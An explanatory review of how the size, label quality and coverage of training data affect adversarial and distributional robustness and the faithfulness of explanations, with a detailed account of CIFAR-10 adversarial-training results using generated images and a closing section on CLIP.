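# How the Size and Quality of Training Data Affect the Robustness and Explainability of Machine Learning Models

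## What robustness, explanations and data quality mean

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. In its most common form, supervised learning, a developer collects training data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct outputs (labels). An algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a model until its outputs match the labels. Developers usually judge the finished model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on a test set of labelled examples not used in training. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness, the ability to cope with inputs unlike the training data, or explainability, the extent to which people can work out why the model gave a particular answer. The size and quality of the training data affect both robustness and explainability.

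Suppose a developer wants a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls, and landbirds, such as woodpeckers. The developer gathers photographs that volunteers have labeled with the correct class.

### How training data fall short

The simplest problem is having too few examples. Many rules can correctly sort a training set of forty photographs, including useless ones such as "a bird with red on it is a landbird". One photograph of an oystercatcher, a shorebird with a bright red bill, would eliminate that rule. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) report in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers, that a model needs more data to resist deliberate attacks than for accuracy alone, and that the number of examples required grows with the number of input values in each example.

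The labels may also be wrong. Label noise can be uniform, as when volunteers misclick and every photograph is equally likely to be mislabeled. But human annotators' errors tend to follow a pattern. For example, volunteers will mark many dippers as waterbirds because these small songbirds feed in streams. Such natural noise is concentrated in the hard cases, so it can teach a model a consistent false rule, while uniform noise mostly makes the true rule harder to learn.

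Rare cases may be missing from the training data. Most people photograph gulls by the sea, so a training set may hold thousands of gulls over water and hardly any in a ploughed field. Coverage is how much of the variety the model will encounter in use is present in the data. This set has poor coverage, and adding more photos of gulls over water would not improve it. The gap also lets a model score well through a shortcut, detecting water, because water in the background predicts the label "waterbird" almost perfectly in this set. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but does not hold in general is called a spurious correlation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds around this pairing of bird and background.

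Developers respond to these faults with data curation, the deliberate choice of what goes into the training set. They add photographs, fix wrong labels, balance common and rare cases, or filter out poor examples. Some of the added data may be synthetic, meaning that a generative model produced it. An attacker can also plant harmful examples in the training set, which is called data poisoning.

### Robustness to attack

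Researchers use the word robustness for several things. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, observes that the literature commonly sorts them into two broad categories. Adversarial robustness concerns intentional manipulation of the input, while natural robustness concerns changes that arise on their own where the model is used.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model errs. The altered gull looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it "landbird", often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how this can happen in a simple model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ input values by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive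 and down where it is negative, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single value changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with $n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so with weights of the same average size the same invisible shift moves the total 49 times as far. Neural networks are more complicated, but the paper argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error.

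The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs that have already undergone an attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for all the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that is large when the model's output is far from the label. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the photograph, chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum over $\delta$ is the attack, which uses the allowed perturbation that makes the loss largest. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$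 is the average of this worst loss over photographs and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum over $\theta$ is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make this average as small as possible.

The algorithm alternates between the two parts. For each batch of photographs, it runs an attack of several small gradient steps, moving the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves, and then updates the parameters on the attacked photographs as if they were ordinary ones. Each attack step requires another gradient computation, which makes training slow. Because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, the algorithm averages the loss over the training set. A small worst-case loss on this set means that the model resists these attacks on the training photographs. Whether it also resists them on new photographs depends on how well the training set represents those photographs,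 which depends partly on the amount of data.

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for such defences, defines it as the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack limit. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the benchmark's most common limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by up to eight. Checking every possible perturbation is computationally infeasible, so testers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might have caused more errors. A weak attack makes a fragile model look robust, so RobustBench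 runs a fixed ensemble of four different attacks, and its maintainers welcome further attacks from outside.

### Robustness to changed conditions

A model can fail even when nobody is attacking it. For example, it may be trained on photographs taken on sunny days with good cameras, then used on photographs taken in fog with old phones. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) lists sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and drift over time among the everyday causes of failure. This kind of difference between the training data and the data the model later receives is called a distribution shift.

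*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as cameras, hospitals or countries. In one form of shift, the test domains are entirely new. For example, an animal classifier trained on pictures from some wildlife cameras is used on others, with different vegetation and light, because no training set can include every place where someone may put a camera. In the other form, called subpopulation shift, every domain was present in training but the proportions change, so a group that was rare in the training data becomes common in use. The two forms can overlap, as when a domain appears only a handful of times in the training set.

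The natural measure of robustness to new domains is accuracy on a shifted test set, usually reported with accuracy on an unshifted one to show the drop. A good score on one shift is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Koh and his co-authors point to models that withstand artificial image corruptions but fail when the test images come from another dataset.

Average accuracy can hide a model's weakness to changes in the proportions of subgroups. If a test set has 950 photographs with the usual background and 50 with an unusual one, a classifier that gets 98 percent of the usual ones and 40 percent of the unusual ones right still has an overall accuracy of 95.1 percent. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst, here 40 percent. The groups must be chosen before it can be computed. Sagawa and colleagues form one for each combination of label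 and suspected shortcut, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The measure does not detect reliance on a shortcut that nobody suspected, because no group is formed for it.

### Four kinds of explanation

When the classifier calls a gull a landbird, its developer will want to know why. The most common tool is feature attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from each input feature. For images, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores form a saliency map, an image that highlights the most influential regions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups the methods by technique. Some cover parts of the image with grey squares and record how the output changes.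 Others compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Still others, such as LIME, fit a simple linear model that approximates the classifier's behaviour on inputs similar to one photograph.

A widely used family of explanation methods, which includes SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory to handle features that work together. For example, a model's score for "waterbird" might be 0.5 with the beak and the background both hidden, 0.6 with only the beak visible, 0.7 with only the background visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the beak adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The same calculation gives the background 0.25. The two values sum to 0.4, which is the rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of features, so SHAP approximates the average.

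Researchers can also look inside the network, which consists of layers of simple units. A pattern of activity among these units is called an interpretable feature if it responds consistently to something a person can name, such as webbed feet or open water. Even if a feature correlates with webbed feet, the network may not use it, so researchers alter or switch off the activity and check whether the output changes.

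A different approach is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Such a model might label a bird a waterbird if its feet are webbed or its bill is longer than its head, and a landbird otherwise. The model is then its own explanation, though how far this holds for larger models is open to doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need to be tested. They cite attention mechanisms, a component of language models that researchers had considered readable until later work cast doubt on it.

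Finally, an explanation can trace a prediction back to training examples. For instance, the model may have classified the gull as a landbird because three gulls in the training set were mislabelled. A developer can check this directly by removing one training photograph, retraining the model and seeing how the prediction changes, then repeating this for every photograph, but thousands of photographs require thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate the same changes without retraining, using the gradients and curvature of the loss, but they rely on mathematical assumptions that neural networks do not strictly meet. Removing examples one at a time also misses joint effects. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs, deleting either one may change nothing because the other remains. Of the four kinds of explanation, this is the most directly useful for data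 curation because it identifies particular examples that a developer can inspect.

### Faithfulness and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A developer may well accept a saliency map that highlights a gull's beak and wings, but the map is unfaithful if the model relied on the water. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model works, and suggest that this combination may be the worst case. They argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation.

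The opposite case, which is just as important for work on flawed data, is a faithful explanation of a bad model. It will look wrong because it shows the model using the water. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) therefore treats fidelity, another word for faithfulness, as something to evaluate separately, because nobody can infer it from a model's robustness or from the plausibility of its explanations.

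Testers usually measure an explanation's faithfulness by deleting parts of the input. Removing the parts that the explanation names as important should lower the model's score for its answer by a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those parts should lower it by little (sufficiency). Both tests are reasonable, but they can disagree. Suppose a model recognises a gull either from beak and legs together or from water and horizon together, with a score of 0.95 when at least one pair is complete and 0.5 otherwise. An explanation that names beak and legs passes the sufficiency test, because those two alone keep the score at 0.95. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because deleting them leaves water and horizon, so the score does not change. An explanation that names beak and water does well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, because the score falls to 0.5 whether those parts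 are deleted or are the only ones kept. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures and a third common one can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by how the explanations will be used. Any claim that one model's explanations are "more faithful" than another's therefore needs to specify the test.

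An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input, the training sample or the random seed (the arbitrary starting point of training) changes slightly. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such properties, uses the terms "robustness" and "sensitivity" for stability under changes to the input. This kind of stability matters because people assume that an explanation of one photograph also applies to a nearly identical one. However, a method can be perfectly stable without explaining anything, for example by always highlighting the centre of the picture. An explanation may also be unstable because the model itself is, in which case the instability accurately reflects the model. When explanations differ between two models trained on different samples of the same data, the explanation method may be at fault, or the data may have been insufficient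 to determine which features the model should use.

### Memorising the training data

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones. It connects label noise to both robustness and explanation. Classical statistics treats interpolation as a warning sign, on the view that a model flexible enough to reproduce every error in its data has learned the errors along with the pattern and will do badly on new examples.

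Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that neural networks do not fit this picture. They replaced all the labels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with random ones, so that there was no real pattern to learn. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78 percent on test images, about what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100 percent on the training set but scored 85.75 percent on the test images. Its capacity to memorise had not stopped it from learning the real pattern when there was one. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

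*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a polynomial to explain why the capacity to memorise does so little harm. The polynomial has terms up to the 150th power, with a penalty that grows steeply with the power, so the fit uses high powers only when low ones are not enough. This model fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but uses the high powers to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. Flexibility and a preference for simple solutions are therefore enough to reproduce the behaviour that seemed peculiar to neural networks. In neural networks, the preference comes from the architecture and the training process. Wilson also notes that long-standing theorems guarantee low error on new data for any model that fits its training data well and compresses to a small file.

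Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are not satisfied with appeals to simplicity. How simple a single model is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that robustly ties any such notion of simplicity to success on new data. Wilson's guarantees hold only relative to a coding scheme fixed in advance. They do not explain why training on natural images should produce a model that has a short description under that scheme, which remains an open question.

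If a fraction $q$ of the labels is unpredictable noise, even the best possible classifier errs on that fraction of new examples, but an interpolating model still has zero error on its training set, however many examples it has. A developer therefore cannot tell from perfect training accuracy that labels are wrong. Test accuracy is only a partial guide, because it averages over typical photographs. A model that has fitted a mislabelled gull must give the wrong answer at that photograph and perhaps in a small region around it, where few test photographs will fall but an attacker can search.

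## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, from 50,000 to 500 million images

Much of what researchers know about data and adversarial robustness comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of subjects such as birds, horses and trucks. An ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard has 94.78 percent accuracy on unattacked test images but 0.0 percent robust accuracy under the usual attack limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and his co-authors, which used only the 50,000 training images, reaches 44.04 percent robust accuracy. Later gains came from better training methods, larger networks and, above all, more images.

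### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed with a toy problem why 50,000 images might be too few. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. The classes have opposite centres, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, and an example is its class centre plus noise:

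$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

The entries of $z$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The entries of $\theta^*$ have typical size 1, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise is much larger than the signal in any single entry, but all the entries together still reveal the class.

The learner has to estimate $\theta^*$ from labelled examples. For standard accuracy, one example is enough. A classifier that takes $w = yx$ as its estimate, and checks whether a new example points the same way as $w$ or the opposite way, will almost always have an error rate of 1 percent or less. If an attacker may shift every entry by up to $\varepsilon$, the number of examples $n$ that a robust classifier needs lies within these bounds, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants:

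$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

For an attack of fixed size, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as standard learning, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples than the lower bound, every learning algorithm, however much computing power it uses, has a robust error of nearly one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

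The gap grows with dimension because the attacker can exploit many small errors at once. The estimate $w$ from one example is wrong by roughly $d^{1/4}$ in every entry. On an ordinary new example, these errors are random and mostly cancel, while the true signal adds up to a score of about $d$ for the correct class. The attacker's shifts all add up, as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, and lower the score by about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. This exceeds $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is larger than $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the errors in $w$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so the attack fails once $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 388 for a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528.

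The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, because a small sample contains too little information about $\theta^*$. When $n$ is small, the best available estimate of $\theta^*$ has entries smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can subtract that estimate from every example of one class and add it to every example of the other. A learner that has only the sample then cannot distinguish the two classes.

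The result depends on the kind of data. In a second toy problem, every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, had proved much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples their MNIST networks needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Xiong and colleagues caution that most of the theory in this area relies on similarly simple distributions and on assumptions that real datasets do not meet.

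Schmidt and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on real images. They trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and kept the best result at each size. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, the only dataset large enough to show both accuracies levelling off, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, their network resisted nearly every attack on its training images but only 47 percent of attacks on test images, although it correctly classified about 87 percent of unattacked test images. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on its training images, but that robustness generalized poorly to new ones.

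### Unlabelled photographs, then generated ones

More training images can be collected without labeling them by hand, because an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can label new photographs with few mistakes. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Schmidt, used this method, and its network has a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent on RobustBench. Mądry's network has 44.04 percent, but the extra images explain only part of the difference, since training methods had also improved. A fairer comparison is between two networks with the same architecture in a 2020 paper by Gowal and colleagues. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 57.14 percent, and the one trained with extra photographs reached 65.87 percent.

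Extra photographs that match a dataset are not always available, so researchers began generating images instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier with 100 million images from a diffusion model and reached 66.10 percent, slightly more than they had achieved with extra photographs.

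This is surprising because the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. Apart from the assumptions its designers built in, it had no information that the classifier lacked. Training a generator on 50,000 images and then training a classifier on its output are together one algorithm for learning from 50,000 images. If those images had held too little information to support more than 57 percent, generated images could not have helped. Part of the shortage that Schmidt and colleagues diagnosed therefore arose because adversarial training failed to extract information already in the data.

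Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the older diffusion model with a newer one and raised the record to 70.69 percent with 50 million generated images. They also ran a comparison that varied only the number of images, keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Each pass, or epoch, covered 50,000 images regardless of how many were available, so a larger collection added variety without adding computation. The table gives a mid-sized network's robust accuracy at its best point during training and at the end.

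| Generated images added | Best robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without generated images, robust accuracy on the test set peaks early and then falls by nine points, while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can memorise their training images while losing little accuracy on new ones, but under adversarial training, memorisation substantially reduces robust accuracy on new images. Adding half a million generated images to the training data eliminates robust overfitting.

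The next 49.5 million images add less than two points, partly because the training was too short to make use of them. When Wang and colleagues trained the same network on 20 million images with larger batches, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised its final robust accuracy from 63.84 to 67.30 percent. Doubling the length of training did not help without generated images, so data and computation need to increase together.

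The quality of the images matters too. The standard measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both sets go through a fixed, previously trained image network, and the tester records the network's internal activity for each image. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of that activity for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ the same for the generated ones, then

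$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same average activity and the same pattern of variation around it. FID describes the whole collection, not any single picture. Wang and colleagues note that images from the older and newer diffusion models look alike to the eye, although the models' published FIDs are 3.17 and 1.97. A generator that copied its training images would score close to zero while adding nothing new, so a low FID is useful only if the images are also varied.

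Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps in the diffusion model. Training with a million images made in five steps, which had an FID of 35.54, gave a robust accuracy of 57.78 percent, still higher than training without generated images. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81 percent, and twenty steps gave an FID of 1.82 and a robust accuracy of 63.35 percent.

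### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether larger networks and more training data would eventually solve the problem of adversarial robustness. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data, and added data quality as a third variable.

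The experiments covered eight WideResNet networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Three image generators, one of them run with five different numbers of steps, supplied seven synthetic datasets with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Every network trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from four of these datasets, and on 5, 10 and 30 million from the other three. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once. Each training step attacked the images ten times before updating the network, so it took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

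With their fitted constants filled in, the formula for the loss $L$ of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} \;+\; \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} \;+\; 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The formula predicts a loss that combines errors on unattacked and attacked test images, and it has three terms. The first shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a minimum loss that neither a larger network nor a larger dataset can reduce. Lower-quality images, which have a higher FID, raise this minimum and shrink the second term, so adding images reduces the loss less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on their best dataset and the two FID exponents to three other datasets. The formula then matched the results on two held-out datasets, but it fitted poorly once they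 included the worst images.

A second fitted relation converts loss into robust accuracy: $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. As an example, take the largest network that the team trained, with 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65. The three terms are

$$L \approx 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695$$

which corresponds to a robust accuracy of just under 74 percent. The actual network scored 73.71 percent. The agreement is a little less exact than it looks, since the relation refers to a cheaper attack than RobustBench's, under which accuracy is about one point higher.

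The floor accounts for most of the loss in this example. According to the formula, using ten times as many images, or 5 billion, would cut the second term from 0.075 to 0.044 and raise robust accuracy by 2.3 points, to about 76 percent. Keeping 500 million images but perfecting the generator, so that their FID fell to zero, would raise accuracy by nearly twice as much, 4.3 points, to about 78 percent.

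Data quality also changes how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues took the best run at each level of computation and measured how network size and dataset size grew with computation. With the worst images, the best network size grew as computation to the power 0.73 and the best dataset size as computation to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the computation should use a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With images of FID 1.76, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so the network should be 3.6 times as large, with 2.7 times as many images. For good data, the formula gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52, close to an even split.

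By this standard, Wang and colleagues' record-setting network was too large for its 50 million images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more data and reached 71.59 percent. Their largest run then set the record of 73.71 percent, with 93.68 percent on unattacked images. Its 500 million training samples came from 300 million distinct generated images, so many were repeated, and the training also included one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7 percent, which also beat the previous record.

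Even with unlimited computation, training on images of FID 1.65 cannot get below the floor of 0.561, which corresponds to about 84 percent robust accuracy. With perfect images the floor is 0.48, and robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimate that reaching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record run took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. According to the fitted constants, the best use of $10^{30}$ operations would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

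These last figures are much less certain than the 73.71 percent. The experiments behind the formula stopped at 316 million parameters and 100 million images, and an estimate for $10^{30}$ operations extends the curve by more than nine orders of magnitude. The plateau also depends on which formula is used. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second one that handles the worst images better. Its floor for perfect data is 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion puts the plateau at about 87 percent. Returns clearly diminish in the runs themselves, but the exact height of the plateau remains uncertain.

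### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100 percent might mean that the networks are inadequate, or that some attacked images have no correct label. The benchmark assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack.

Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled each attacked image and stated whether their confidence was low or high. The people then labelled the original versions, and on average their accuracy was 25 percent lower on the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people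 made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, such as a bird instead of a cat. The remaining invalid images no longer clearly showed anything.

This happens because the network is already fairly robust. An attacker can fool a fragile network with a pattern that means nothing to people, but to fool a robust one, the attacker often has to add or remove features that people also use to recognise an object. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, such changes can fit within the attack's limit. Removing the 727 images from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. Attacks during training can also change what people see in an image. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that a training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, while its label remained "horse". Adversarial training can thus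 produce its own label noise, which Xiong and colleagues count among the causes of adversarial vulnerability.

The study was small, with only three human raters, all of them members of the research team with no special training for the task. The figure of 727 also depends on the rule for validity. The estimate of human performance, 90.46 percent, assumes that people would correctly label all of the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, which nobody tested. Nor did anyone design attacks to fool the human raters, as the benchmark does with networks. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the human estimate and the predicted plateau as supporting each other because they are close. But the human estimate comes from attacks on one network, and the plateau comes from a curve that could reasonably level off at 87 percent. The examples do establish that some of the benchmark's attacked images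 are unfair, though the number of such images is still a rough estimate.

### Results since 2024

In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench, at 73.71 percent. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds to the same trained network an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal activity, and it initially scored 75.28 percent. The standard attacks rely on gradients, which the added operation disrupts. An attack adapted to get around this cut the score to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the higher figure in its survey of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models, none of them newer than 2024.

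Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97 percent under the same set of attacks in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which is better than any result on the leaderboard. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Researchers had considered transformers unsuitable for small datasets because transformers overfit easily, but generated images removed that obstacle. A smaller version of the transformer reached 56.85 percent with CIFAR-10 alone, under an attack that requires less computation. It reached 73.77 percent with nine generated images for every real one and 73.56 percent with generated images only, so the original photographs add almost nothing to the classifier's training once a good generator is available.

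This result also bears on the scaling law, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted only to WideResNets. Wu and colleagues used the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had generated, and trained for up to 10,000 epochs. If an epoch has 50,000 images, as it did for Wang and colleagues, their transformer saw 500 million samples, as many as the record WideResNet, and did better with a sixth as many distinct generated images. The constants in the law, and perhaps the ceiling, therefore depend on the architecture, and variety beyond 50 million images may matter less than the law implies.

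Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also question the importance of image quality, suggesting that realism may not be the main reason generated images help. They trained classifiers to match the internal activity of a diffusion model in addition to learning from its images. With the same 50 million images, this raised a transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31 to 72.03 percent. With no generated images, it raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 55.27 to 57.71 percent. Matching an otherwise similar network that had learned to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them up made the classifier worse than matching no network at all. Learning to generate images thus seems to teach a model something about the 50,000 photographs that learning to classify them does not, and the generated images are one way to pass this on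 to a classifier. The gains are small, however, and the experiments of Wang and colleagues clearly show that very poor images help much less than good ones.

The approach also works on ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images and raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40 to 54.34 percent against a weaker attack of 4/255. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the study of scaling to language-model classifiers and measures how the compute needed for adversarial training grows with model size.

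Robust models are still less accurate on unattacked images than ordinary models, though more data narrows the gap. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding 50 million generated images improved robust accuracy and also raised accuracy on unattacked images from 84.55 to 91.24 percent. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65 percent on unattacked images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5 percent. On average, these robust models resist about seven attacks in ten but make roughly thirteen times as many errors on unattacked images as the best ordinary model.

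All of these gains require adversarial training, which takes nine times as much computation per step, and they protect against one narrowly defined attack. Developers of large vision models more often rely on large numbers of natural photographs from the web. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that larger models of this kind are harder to mislead with a mix of masks, corruptions and random changes.

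## Size and variety of training images in CLIP and other web-scale models

CLIP, the best-known of these web-trained models, was released by OpenAI in 2021 after training on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. One of its two networks converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training uses a contrastive loss, which adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding is more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a user writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a gull" and "a photo of a woodpecker", and CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's, without needing labelled examples of either class.

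The standard ImageNet training set has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers later collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original procedure. People label both test sets about equally well, but most models trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. CLIP models score only about 6 points lower. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigated what caused the difference.

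### Effective robustness

Comparing drops in accuracy can mislead, because a model that is better on the original test set is usually better on the shifted one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models to separate the two effects. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to these models and defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its distance above the curve:

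$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

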